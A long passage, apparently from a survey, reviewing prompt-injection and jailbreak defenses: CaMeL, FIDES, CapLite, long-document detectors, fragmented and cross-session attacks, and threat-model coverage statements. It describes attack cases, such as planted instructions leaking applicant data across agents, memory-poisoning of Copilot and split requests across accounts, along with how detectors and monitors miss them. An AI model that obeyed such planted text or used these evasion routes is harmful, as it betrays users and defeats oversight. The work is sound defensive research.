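3. If the program needs to understand a text, for example to summarize it, it passes the text to a second model that has no access to tools.
4. Software tracks where every value came from and checks each tool call against security rules before allowing it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the notes could spoil the summary, but it can't add another email, because the planning model wrote the program before the agent opened the notes. If the program contains a choice, such as replying only to urgent messages, outside text can influence which option the program takes but can't add a new one.

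This protection doesn't depend on the attack's wording, language, position or length. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their test because the attacks would certainly have failed in most of their scenarios. They also note that such systems suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce how much an agent can do.

### What CaMeL costs

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 models with publicly available parameters, most of them small. In 13,935 test runs with an attack, the attacker succeeded 2,322 times without a defense and 20 times with CaMeL. Seventeen of those 20 successes were on one very small model.

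When there were no attacks, agents completed 24.9% of their tasks with CaMeL and 59.4% without it. With CaMeL, they also used more than three times as many tokens, 93,700 per run instead of 28,000. The main difficulty was writing a working program, and on one model, 68% of the runs never produced a usable one.

Larger models should do better. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo from CaMeL's early tests. But Chang and colleagues measured a completion rate of only 27.5% on their own cases, where CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%.

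Xu and colleagues also tested systems in which the agent's model writes the security rules itself. One of these, Progent, has the model list the actions it may take, and it let through 676 attacks. An attacker can use a bad permission written by the model, whereas a bad program written for CaMeL usually leaves the task unfinished.

Their own system, CapLite, takes its rules from the tool descriptions and the user's request. It fixes the list of actions before reading any outside text, and it accepts a recipient, amount or web address only if the user stated it. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 runs, not counting attacks that only tried to place a sentence in the agent's final answer, which CapLite doesn't try to stop. Agents used 17,100 tokens per run but completed only 28.1% of their tasks.

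### Information-flow control

CaMeL's last step is a form of information-flow control, an older method in computer security that attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict where the data can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES around this method at Microsoft.

Each piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines two pieces, the result takes the more restrictive label:

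trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining labels. A second label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. A typical policy allows an important action, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision to take it is based entirely on trusted data. Another allows a message to be sent only if every recipient has permission to read all the data used to write it.

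A simple agent with these rules soon becomes useless, because one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, and the planning model receives only the variables' names. FIDES can also query a separate model about the hidden text and restrict the reply to yes or no, which is enough to find out whether an email requests a meeting. The email's author could still make the answer wrong, but couldn't use it to send the planning model a new instruction.

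Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without using the yes-or-no feature. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none with them on. AgentDojo's automatic check still reported three successes with the policies on. The researchers inspected such cases by hand and did not count attacks that the policies had blocked, actions that the policies allowed, or changes to text that did not affect the agent's actions. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, though attackers may still have influenced the agent's text or its permitted actions.

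The policies cost the agent many of its tasks. These are the completion rates without attacks:

| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the task completion lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies rarely interfered and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. FIDES can also be expensive. On 17 computer-use tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), FIDES used about 52 million input tokens and cost $76, while CaMeL used about 3 million and cost $5.40.

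### When the labels are wrong

CaMeL and FIDES replace assumptions about an attack's form with an assumption about its source, that the system knows which text an attacker could have written. In their test, Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. Every attack therefore arrived with the correct label, so the test doesn't show how hard it is to label text correctly. An operator has to decide without a list of the attacks whether to trust a calendar invitation from a colleague, or a file that the company stores but a customer wrote.

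Labels can also be lost when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, a coordinator had the results summarized, and a messaging agent sent the summary to a member of staff. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. An instruction planted in the database then made the messaging agent send the applicants' details to an outsider as well, even though all three agents had followed their rules.

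The repair sends instructions and outside data separately so that the label stays with the data. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repaired version. Attacks rarely got through the gap in that test, but a guarantee must also hold against an attacker who looks for it.

These systems also trust the user's request. Tallam and Miller object that an attacker can trick a user into entering a harmful prompt, and that a planted instruction can survive in a summary and mislead the person who reads it. CaMeL's rules govern the agent's actions, so they don't stop either attack.

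Some legitimate tasks look like attacks even when the labels are correct. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. FIDES blocks most of the resulting transactions by design, because the instructions come from an untrusted source. CapLite handles a milder version of the problem by asking the user to confirm a recipient or amount that appears only in outside text. This leaves the decision to the user, who knows what the request meant, but it works only if confirmations are rare enough that people still read them.

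## Defenses that expect a short input holding the whole attack, 2026

Restricting an agent's actions doesn't help much when its task is to judge a document. A planted instruction can get a paper a higher score or hide a bad clause in a contract without any tool call, so the operator still has to check the text. Many detectors rely on two assumptions: that the payload makes up a large share of what the detector reads at once, and that a single inspected input contains the entire payload. A one-sentence instruction in a forty-page contract violates the first, and an instruction spread over several files violates the second.

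### Truncation and dilution

Small detectors can read only a limited number of tokens at a time. Of 14 whose settings Liu lists, ten read at most 512, and the others read 1,024 or 2,048. Liu ran them as their documentation describes, which for most meant dropping everything after the limit. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested detectors on two collections of contracts with a median length of about 6,400 tokens. A detector that reads only the first 512 tokens would cover about 8% of a contract of that length.

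A detector can also miss a payload through dilution, in which the detector processes the payload but the harmless text around it lowers the score. This happened to ProtectAI v2 in *Confidently Wrong*.

Heimann and colleagues measured dilution by giving each detector the same instructions alone and inside contracts, which they split into 512-token windows. Four of the instructions were open commands to the model, and five imitated contract clauses. The percentages below cover only commands that the detector flagged when they stood alone, and only contracts that it had not flagged before the researchers added anything:

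| Detector | Commands flagged alone | Contracts flagged with those commands inside | Clauses flagged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3 of 4 | 2% | 0 of 5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 4 of 4 | 9% | 3 of 5 |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% | 1 of 5 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 3 of 4 | 67% | 2 of 5 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2 of 4 | 90% | 0 of 5 |

ProtectAI v2 flagged 9% of the attacks, the same rate at which it flagged harmless additions. Its figures cover only 11 contracts because it had flagged most of the contracts before any change.

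Dilution explains why detectors missed commands that they could recognize alone, but most of the imitation clauses went undetected even with no other text around them. Shorter windows wouldn't help with those, because the detectors didn't recognize the wording itself.

### LongPIBench

In August 2026, several of DataSentinel's developers published *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long inputs. Its four tasks are reviewing a paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change and summarizing an email thread. The inputs run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, while most earlier benchmarks used tens to a few hundred. Each task has 100 documents that GPT-5 wrote, plus a set of real ones, such as rejected conference papers.

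Results changed most for MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama trained to ignore planted instructions. It is a protected model, not a detector, so its failures don't come from a cut-off input or a badly placed threshold. Attacks succeeded against it at most 1% of the time on three older benchmarks, but every time on LongPIBench's synthetic paper reviews and 78% of the time on average across all four tasks. Liu and colleagues tested only the 8B version and warn that the result may not apply to the stronger 70B one.

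To isolate the effect of length, the researchers varied how much of each paper the model received. Attacks on MetaSecAlign never succeeded when it received only the abstract, and succeeded 2% of the time when it received the abstract and two more sections. They report 78% for the full paper, but this figure is doubtful. It equals the model's average over all four tasks, and the figures for the other six conditions in that comparison also match their four-task averages. Elsewhere, they report 100% for full papers. They may have taken the full-paper figures in this comparison from their overall results, in which case the full-paper test may not have used the same attack as the shorter ones. Long documents still seem much harder for this model, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of the change comes from length alone.

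Liu and colleagues also tested detectors. The ranges below cover the four tasks with synthetic documents:

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's DeBERTa detector | 0% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |

Prompt Guard 2's false positive rate conflicts with the results of the contract study, in which the 86M version flagged about 1% of harmless contracts in one collection and 0.2% in the other. The two teams used different documents and may also have set up the detector differently, so a false positive rate measured on one kind of long document does not reliably predict the rate on another.

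Splitting the documents into segments didn't solve the problem, because no segment size gave any detector a good balance between missed attacks and false alarms. With small segments, most detectors missed fewer attacks but flagged many more harmless documents. Larger segments had the opposite effect.

Liu and colleagues varied the attack's position only on an undefended model, so they did not measure detection rates by position. Attacks on code reviews succeeded 53% of the time when placed at the start of the input, 85% in the middle and 87% at the end. For résumés, position made no difference. A detector that truncates long code changes would therefore read only the start, where attacks worked least often.

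### Why windows cause false alarms

The usual alternative to truncation is to check a document one window at a time and flag it if any window scores above the threshold. This covers the whole text and limits dilution, but as with erase-and-check, more checks mean more false alarms. If each harmless window has an independent probability *p* of setting off the detector, the probability that a harmless document with *N* windows does so is

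1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With a 1% false positive rate per window and 402 windows, the detector flags 98% of harmless documents. To keep the rate for whole documents at *α*, the rate per window has to be

1 − (1 − *α*)^(1/*N*)

To flag no more than 5% of harmless documents when each has 402 windows, a detector can flag only about 0.013% of harmless windows, or one in 7,800. That requires a much higher threshold, which will make the detector miss more attacks unless it separates attacks from harmless text extremely well.

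The effect is serious even with far fewer windows. The contracts in Heimann and colleagues' collections had a median of 13 windows. ProtectAI v2 flagged 61% of the harmless contracts in one collection and 43% in the other, and deepset's detector flagged 91% and 100%. If every contract had 13 windows with independent errors, a false positive rate of only 7% per window would lead to 61% of the contracts being flagged.

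The detectors' errors weren't independent. For some detectors, up to 97% of the variation in scores came from which contract the detector was reading rather than from what the researchers had added. The same companies could therefore face repeated false alarms because of how they write or format their contracts.

### Testing length and position separately

DeFuse, from September 2026, is one of the few detectors whose developers tested length and position. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues designed it to detect planted instructions that take effect only after a later event (*Defusing Explosive Prompts*, 2026). It moves a 15-word window through the text five words at a time, scores each window with a small classifier, and uses the highest score as the document's score.

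For the length test, they used 500 harmless documents and 500 with an attack in the middle at each of seven lengths. These are the results for four of them, with the same threshold throughout:

| Words | AUC | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0000 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 30.6% |
| 500 | 0.9996 | 85.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.9978 | 100% |

DeFuse still scored almost all the attacks higher than the harmless documents, which is why its AUC was high even though its threshold was useless. The false alarms at 100, 500 and 1,000 words closely match the formula with a false positive rate of about 2% per window.

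The attack's position made almost no difference to AUC, which stayed between 0.9998 and 0.9999 whether the attack was at the start, at the end or at any of three points in between. But all the documents were 100 words long before the researchers added the attack, so the test doesn't show whether position matters in a long report.

Szczepaniak and colleagues also set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless emails and used it on other kinds of text. When they cut every document to 100 words, the false positive rate stayed between 3.6% and 8.5%. At full length, it rose to 46% on Wikipedia articles and 83.9% on government reports, which had a median length of 6,690 words. They attribute the increase to length, but that may not fully explain it. DeFuse flagged 17.7% of a collection of web pages with almost the same median length as the emails, although a few very long pages could account for this.

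How well DeFuse protected an agent also depended on the threshold. In AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time without a defense and 3.0% with DeFuse set to flag 5% of harmless tool outputs. The researchers had aimed to flag 1%, but so many harmless outputs scored close to the maximum that the nearest usable threshold flagged only 0.1%, and attacks then succeeded 25.8% of the time. Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test an attacker who rewords the instruction to evade DeFuse, so DeFuse's high AUC applies only to the kind of wording their generator produced.

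### Cheaper ways to check every window

A second check can remove false alarms without raising the threshold. Heimann and colleagues had the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 read every 512-token window, then sent only the windows it flagged to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. On their private collection of contracts, this caught 90% of the planted instructions and produced no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything. They didn't measure the delay, which could matter to someone waiting for a review.

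MINE avoids detection altogether and keeps only the passages that help answer the user's question. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, divide the text into passages of at least 50 characters and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method looks for a set of passages *C* that maximizes

−½ log(1 − *s*²) − *α* · Var(*C*)

Here *s* is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen passages, Var(*C*) is how much the passages differ in meaning, and *α* is the weight given to that difference. With natural logarithms, raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the first term from 0.14 to 0.51. An instruction about an unrelated subject lowers *s* and raises Var(*C*), so the method tends to leave it out.

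Phan and colleagues tested MINE on 694 questions, each with a short text and an expanded version averaging 4,032 words. Ordinary attacks succeeded at most 3.31% of the time on either version. Attacks designed to get past MINE succeeded 4.76% of the time on the short texts and 23.20% on the long ones. Under these attacks, 85% of answers were correct on the short texts and 65% on the long ones.

Some of that difference may come from the settings, because MINE kept five passages from a short text and 40 from a long one. The method reduced computing time, since the model had less text to process. When the long text contained no attack, an answer took 0.78 seconds on average, compared with 2.06 seconds for a trained detector that removes injections.

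MINE suits questions that a few passages can answer, but a reviewer assessing a whole paper can't discard most of it. An instruction about the paper's quality would also be relevant to the task.

### When harmless pieces form a forbidden whole

The defenses described so far can find a payload in a long text if one window or passage contains enough of it. Even the scattered tokens that got past erase-and-check were all in one prompt. Attacks split across several inputs pose a different problem.

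Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, described it for users who want forbidden material. They write a forbidden text *w* as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *eₙ*)

where the *e*'s are harmless pieces and *S* is the structure that combines them. A malicious program, for instance, may consist of functions that are each ordinary code. If the user obtains the pieces in separate conversations, a filter sees only harmless requests and harmless answers. It can judge every one of them correctly and still fail to prevent the result.

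This limits any filter that judges each text alone, however accurate. It doesn't show that such attacks are easy or common, because the user has to know the structure and which pieces to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues give an extreme example. Any forbidden text consists of letters, which a model can safely provide, but a user who knew how to arrange them would already have the text.

The paper also proves an impossibility theorem about filters on a model's output. Suppose the model can apply any reversible code to its answer and the user may know how to decode it. Any harmless-looking output could then be an encoded forbidden text, so a filter that judges meaning would have to allow everything or block everything. Glukhov and colleagues say the theorem doesn't cover input filters.

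For inputs that contain programs, they rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can reliably determine from a program's text whether it has a given kind of behavior. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though the problem remains hard in practice. They did not analyze filters that combine information from several sources, but they expect harmless pieces to get past those too.

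Prompt injections can also be split into fragments. In *Divide and Inject* (September 2026), Lee, Wei and colleagues found that attacks on agents succeeded 61.4% of the time when the instruction was fragmented, compared with 32.8% when it was complete.

### Combining evidence across chunks

An injection in fragments has to bring its pieces together in the same agent's context, so a detector there could, in principle, examine them all. RLM-JB tries to do this without reading a long input in one pass. Shavit (2026), in *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection*, describes the procedure:

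1. A main model standardizes the text and decodes anything that looks encoded.
2. It divides the text into overlapping chunks, so that a cut is less likely to separate words that belong together.
3. Other model calls examine each chunk and return a verdict, a confidence level and any suspicious features.
4. The main model looks for features in different chunks that could form one attack, then decides about the whole input.

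With GPT-5.2, the procedure caught 98% of jailbreaks, while GPT-5.2 alone caught 59.57%. The procedure also flagged 2% of harmless prompts, which a language model had written, and took up to three times as long. The baseline is hard to interpret because Shavit reports both 100% precision, which would mean no false alarms, and a 1.67% false positive rate for it.

The test also provides little evidence about divided attacks. It used jailbreaks from a search method that produces fluent prompts. It also did not measure how much each step contributed, so standardizing the text or reading it in smaller chunks could account for the whole improvement. Shavit says the evaluation doesn't cover attackers who optimize fully against the detector.

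### Keeping a history

Pieces requested in separate conversations never appear in one context, so finding them requires a record of earlier requests. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) calls defenses that keep such a record stateful. Researchers first proposed them for image classifiers, where a long series of nearly identical images was a good sign of an attack. Similarity is much weaker evidence with chatbots because ordinary users often send similar requests. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts, so the record has to cover every user's traffic.

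In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors that could read the whole conversation detected divided misuse better than monitors that saw only the latest message. AUC rose by 0.033 to 0.089 for all nine models that ran both versions. But several of the benchmark's monitors flagged between 15% and 57% of harmless counterparts to the misuse cases, when the target was at most 10%.

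Reading more history also brings back dilution. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) gave a model complete logs of up to 133,000 tokens, far below its limit of one million, and it still missed attacks among the routine activity. The same model found more of them when given a small selection from the log. The benchmark's overall score improved less because it includes a penalty that applies only to the selection. Selection also depends on choosing the right entries before anyone knows which ones belong to an attack.

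*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) limits how much a model has to read by grouping related conversations and sending it only a few suspicious groups. The model reads the conversations in each group together. In simulated traffic, this caught attacks more often and earlier than checking each conversation separately. The benefit was much smaller with 100 times as much background traffic than with ten times as much, and the paper concludes that the method "does not solve" the problem.

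Keeping a history of requests doesn't help if the defender can't tell which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that people can share answers outside the service, where the provider can't see them do it. To the provider, a group pooling its answers may look the same as unrelated users with similar interests. Stricter identity checks would help tell the two apart, but would make the service harder to use and reduce users' privacy.

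## Stating which attacks a defense covers

A provider that can't link a group's accounts can still tell customers that its monitoring doesn't cover misuse split across those accounts. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, call such a statement a negative guarantee. They find that AI researchers have paid more attention to positive guarantees, and they recommend a short description that anyone can use to check whether the defense covers a threat they have thought of.

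Without a threat model, a description of the attacks a defense is meant to stop, nobody can test a security claim fairly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a defense with no threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If a developer says only that a filter stops attacks, a single successful jailbreak disproves the claim, unless the developer replies that the filter was never meant to stop that kind of jailbreak.

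### Formal sets, property lists and attacker descriptions

A developer can define the covered attacks as a formal set of inputs. In image recognition, the usual set contains every picture *x′* that differs from an original *x* by no more than a small amount *ε*:

D(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε*

Here D measures the difference, for example as the largest change to any one pixel. Erase-and-check's certificate uses a set of this kind for text, consisting of harmful requests followed by a suffix of limited length. A reader can check whether an attack belongs to the set, and one successful attack from inside it disproves a guarantee. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack from outside the set doesn't break the defense, though it may show that the defense has limited practical use.

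The set of attacks a defense covers can be defined exactly and still leave out most real attacks. Small pixel changes matter in images because the picture still looks normal to people. Jain and colleagues point out that people don't check the inputs to language models, so an attacker gains little by keeping changes small. A good description of a formal model also lists what the model leaves out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which models attacks on agents mathematically, excludes tools whose reply depends on the query, such as a search engine run by the attacker. An operator whose agent uses such a search engine can see that the results don't apply.

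A list of attack properties is less exact than a formula, but it can describe attacks that are hard to capture in one, such as an instruction that takes effect in a later session. Readers can compare the list with their own application. For example, an agent with no long-term memory doesn't need protection from that attack. Readers can also check whether the developer's test data included each property, but two people may disagree about whether an attack has a given property.

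The remaining option is to state what the attacker knows and how much computation the attack can use. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists four common levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its defenses, a no-box attacker knows nothing and has no direct access, and gray-box and black-box attackers fall in between. Jain and colleagues argued that gray-box robustness should be the practical goal, because companies keep the parameters of models like ChatGPT secret. They also limited attacks to a fixed number of model evaluations, so readers can tell whether a later attack succeeded within that limit or used more.

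A statement of which attacks a defense covers lets readers check whether it was tested against an attacker as strong as the one they expect. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a prompt-rewriting defense, distinguishes attackers who don't know that a defense exists from attackers who know about it but not its exact rule. The paper states that its experiments tested only the first kind. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to that kind of attacker a bare minimum, so a buyer should treat the results as a starting point.

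*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that people who disagree about whether a defense works often have different threat models in mind. In the paper's own threat model, the attacker controls at least one untrusted source, knows the whole design and can keep adjusting the attack, but can't change the model's parameters or the software that enforces the rules.

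Developers can combine these forms. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* limits how rare an attack's word sequences may be and reports how many arithmetic operations the attacker used to find the attack. It measures rarity from counts of short word sequences instead of a language model's probabilities, so researchers can compare attacks on different models by the same standard.

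### Nine dimensions of prompt injection

In November 2026, Chang and colleagues proposed a list of properties for indirect prompt injection. They included a property only if the others couldn't fully express it and if changing it would affect which defenses work. The result has nine dimensions with two categories each:

| Dimension | The two categories | Defenses it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | The system treats the payload's source as untrusted, or as trusted | Information-flow control |
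| Fragmentation | One payload holds the whole attack, or several inputs hold parts of it | Detectors that check each input separately |
| Presentation visibility | The user's normal view shows the payload, or hides it | Human review of sources |
| Instruction interpretability | A reviewer can read the payload directly, or has to translate, decode or reassemble it | Human review and detectors that know fewer languages or encodings than the model |
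| Conditionality | The instruction always applies, or applies only if a stated condition holds | Known-answer detection and MELON, whose tests may not meet the condition |
| Agent state modification | The attack makes no lasting change to the agent, or changes its memory, skills or settings | Defenses that remove or restrict the original text but don't control what the agent stores |
| Topic relation | The attack is unrelated to the user's task, or changes information or actions within it | Fixed plans, which block unrelated actions more easily, and detectors that must separate the attack from relevant text |
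| Intended effect | The attack changes which actions the agent takes, or only the content of those actions and replies | Checks on which tools the agent calls |
| Original-task completion | The attack disrupts the user's task, or leaves it intact | Known-answer checks and human reviewers who look only for the expected result |

Six of these labels depend on something outside the payload. Topic relation, intended effect and original-task completion depend on what the user asked for. Source label depends on how the system assigns trust, visibility on how it displays text, and agent state modification on how it stores memories. If a detector reads only a string of text, its developer therefore has to describe the application to say which of these attacks the detector covers.

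Chang and colleagues use an assistant with long-term memory to show why separate labels help. Information-flow control can limit what an untrusted document makes the assistant do immediately. But if the document gets the assistant to save a malicious rule, the assistant may treat that rule as trusted guidance in a later session. Preventing this requires controls on what the assistant writes to memory, and a general claim to resist prompt injection would hide that gap.

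### Six real attacks and nine benchmarks

Chang and colleagues applied the labels to six attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real systems. The last column lists only each attack's labels from the second category of a dimension:

| System | What the attack did | Labels from the second category |
|---|---|---|
| A tool connecting agents to GitHub | Published information from private code repositories | On-topic, task-preserving |
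| A Claude skill, a reusable set of instructions | Directed the model to run an attacker's command | Trusted source, hidden |
| A command-line assistant on macOS | Leaked data from other rows of a spreadsheet | Conditional, content-only |
| Claude controlling a computer | Got the model to run a destructive command | Needs decoding, on-topic, task-preserving |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Stored an instruction that influenced later conversations | Conditional, agent-modifying, content-only, task-preserving |
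| Devin, a coding agent | Exposed the agent's files to the internet | Multiple payloads |

The macOS case shows that a "content-only" attack can still cause harm. The terminal program that displayed the agent's reply sent the data out. The agent made no extra tool call, so a defense that compares only tool calls would have had nothing to detect.

They then labeled nine benchmarks: AgentDojo, IPIArena, LLMail-Inject, WASP, AgentPI, DualView, Sleeper Memory, Trojan Hippo and StepJack. Most concentrate on attacks that are visible, readable and unconditional, come in a single payload and make no lasting change to the agent. Of the six cases, only the GitHub attack fits that whole description. The researchers chose the cases for their variety, so five out of six isn't an estimate of how often real attacks differ from the benchmarks. But the other five cases do show that the omitted kinds of attack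 have worked on real products.

The less common properties appear mainly in benchmarks built to study them. For example, StepJack covers attacks in several payloads, and Trojan Hippo covers conditional attacks on memory. A large benchmark can still have little variety. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 distinct attacks from a public contest, but they all fall into four scenarios that determine the attacker's goal.

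Even if every property appears in some benchmark, two properties may never appear together. The nine dimensions form 36 pairs, each with four possible combinations of categories, or 144 in total. The nine benchmarks together miss 19 of these combinations (13%). They miss 15 of the 36 that use only second categories (42%), but only four of the other 108.

These figures probably make the benchmarks' coverage look better than it is, because a combination counts as covered if it appears in any one of them. A developer who uses only AgentDojo will miss many more combinations. Counting pairs also doesn't measure coverage of combinations of three or more properties, and there are 512 ways to choose one category from each dimension.

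Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, found a similar imbalance with a different classification, which sorts injections by how the text tries to influence the model. They labeled thousands of examples from a collection of 444,498 and found that contestants in LLMail-Inject favored methods that are relatively rare in the standard benchmarks.

### What 40 new test cases revealed

To see whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo's office setting and had a language model rewrite them. Every new case was conditional, on-topic and content-only. The table shows how many of the 40 new attacks succeeded with each defense:

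| Defense | GPT-5.6-Luna | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 |
| MELON | 8 | 8 |
| DeBERTa detector | 3 | 5 |
| PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections | 3 | 2 |
| CaMeL | 1 | 1 |

None of the original 40 attacks had succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, with or without a defense, so every defense would have scored the same on them as no defense. MELON's weak result fits its known weakness against conditional attacks and attacks that change only the model's reply.

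In the new cases, the defenses also differed in how many tasks the agent completed. On GPT-5.6-Luna, PromptArmor and the DeBERTa detector each let three attacks through, but the agent completed 36 of its 40 tasks with PromptArmor and 16 with the detector. With CaMeL, it completed 11.

With 40 cases and one trial of each, a difference of one or two attacks means little. Chang and colleagues also warn that the new cases sometimes changed the user's task, the attacker's goal or the test for success. The experiment changed three properties at once, so it can't show which one made the attacks more successful.

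An automatic labeling system checked that each new case had the requested properties. Chang and colleagues compared its labels with human ones on 1,049 cases, using four GPT models. The system's labels for fragmentation and interpretability always matched the human ones, but fixed rules assigned those labels, so the match does not measure the models' judgment. The models differed mainly on labels that required interpretation. The three newer models were generally better than GPT-5.4-mini at judging topic relation and task completion, especially in banking. The test did not include source labels.

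Some labeling disagreements came from unclear boundaries between categories. In one banking case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill and the attack asked for a different transfer. A model labeled the attack on-topic because both requests involved payments, while the human label was off-topic because the payments had different purposes. Two developers could claim to cover on-topic attacks and mean different things, so a coverage statement should give an example of each category it uses.

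### A sample coverage statement

The hypothetical statement below describes the windowed perplexity filter that Jain and colleagues tested, as an operator might install it in front of an English-language chatbot. The figures come from their tests, except the result for fluent jailbreaks, which comes from Pratap and colleagues' test of a similar filter. The limits in the last row are examples an operator would need to adjust.

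| Item | Windowed perplexity filter (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To catch adversarial suffixes that a search program has added to a forbidden request |
| Method | The filter divides each message into ten-token windows. It flags the message if any window has a higher perplexity than every window in AdvBench's plain requests. |
| Shape assumption | Every attack contains a stretch of about ten tokens that is more surprising than anything in an ordinary request. |
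| Attacker | Knows how the filter works and can run 513,000 model evaluations |
| Covered | Ordinary 20-token suffixes. The filter caught all of them in tests with five open models. |
| Partly covered | Suffixes that a search program has also optimized for low perplexity. The filter missed 17% of those with 20 tokens, 32% with ten and 27% with five. |
| Not covered | Fluent jailbreaks, of which a similar filter caught none in 3,000 test records; fluent instructions planted in documents; requests divided among several messages |
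| Not tested | Long documents, program code and languages other than English, all of which may cause extra false alarms |
| False positive cost | The filter flags 8.9% of everyday instructions on average, and between 2.5% and 16.2% depending on the model that computes perplexity. If one message in 1,000 is an attack and the filter catches every attack, it raises about 89 false alarms for each real one. |
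| Response to an alarm | Send the message to a second check. Don't block it automatically. |
| Signs that the assumption has failed | The filter misses more than one in ten confirmed suffix attacks in a month; confirmed attacks have about the same perplexity as ordinary messages; or a new search program produces working suffixes below the threshold within the stated budget. |

To use the last row, the operator needs another source of confirmed attacks, such as user reports or a check on the model's answers. If the operator studies only the messages that the filter flags, the filter's detection rate will look perfect even when every new attack gets through.

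Pratap and colleagues offer a way to choose these signs. Before looking at their results, they wrote down what they would expect to see if each defense's assumption failed. For erase-and-check, they predicted that erasing more text wouldn't help if the attack had no separate suffix to remove. The attack success rate was 13.16% whether the defense erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. A broken safety filter could produce the same flat result, so an operator who sees this sign has reason to investigate but can't be sure of the cause.

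They also recommend reporting cases where a defense makes a model less safe. Jailbreaks of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, succeeded 38% of the time with SmoothLLM and 24% without it. That was the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defense, and the researchers didn't adjust their statistical tests for the number of comparisons, so it may be partly due to chance. An operator can check for this by running the same attacks with the defense on and off.

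### Does a public statement help attackers?

A public list of gaps in a defense could save attackers the trouble of finding them. The usual reply is the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system. The cipher's users keep only a key secret and can change it if it leaks.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, give another argument for openness, based on who chooses to look for flaws. Suppose a researcher who would report a flaw values finding it at 2, and an attacker values it at 10. Each has an even chance of finding it first. If secrecy makes examining the system take effort worth 3, the researcher expects to gain 1 and stays away, while the attacker expects to gain 5 and goes ahead. If examining the system takes no effort, both look. Park and Park prove more generally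 that, if enough people are looking, attackers are more likely to find flaws first in closed systems than in open ones.

Neither argument settles the matter for a filter already in use. Kerckhoffs's principle works well for a cipher because the key is a good secret. Carlini and colleagues say a legitimate secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A filter's threshold fails the second condition if an attacker can submit many messages and see which ones the filter blocks. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on keeping the threshold secret, but publishing it could still do harm.

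Park and Park also assume that researchers report flaws so that someone can fix them, but they don't model what happens after the report. A perplexity filter can't detect fluent attacks because it measures the wrong thing, so a developer can't patch the flaw. Hall and colleagues also note that, unlike in ordinary security, describing an AI system fully can make it less useful, because people can learn to game a measure once they know that the system uses it.

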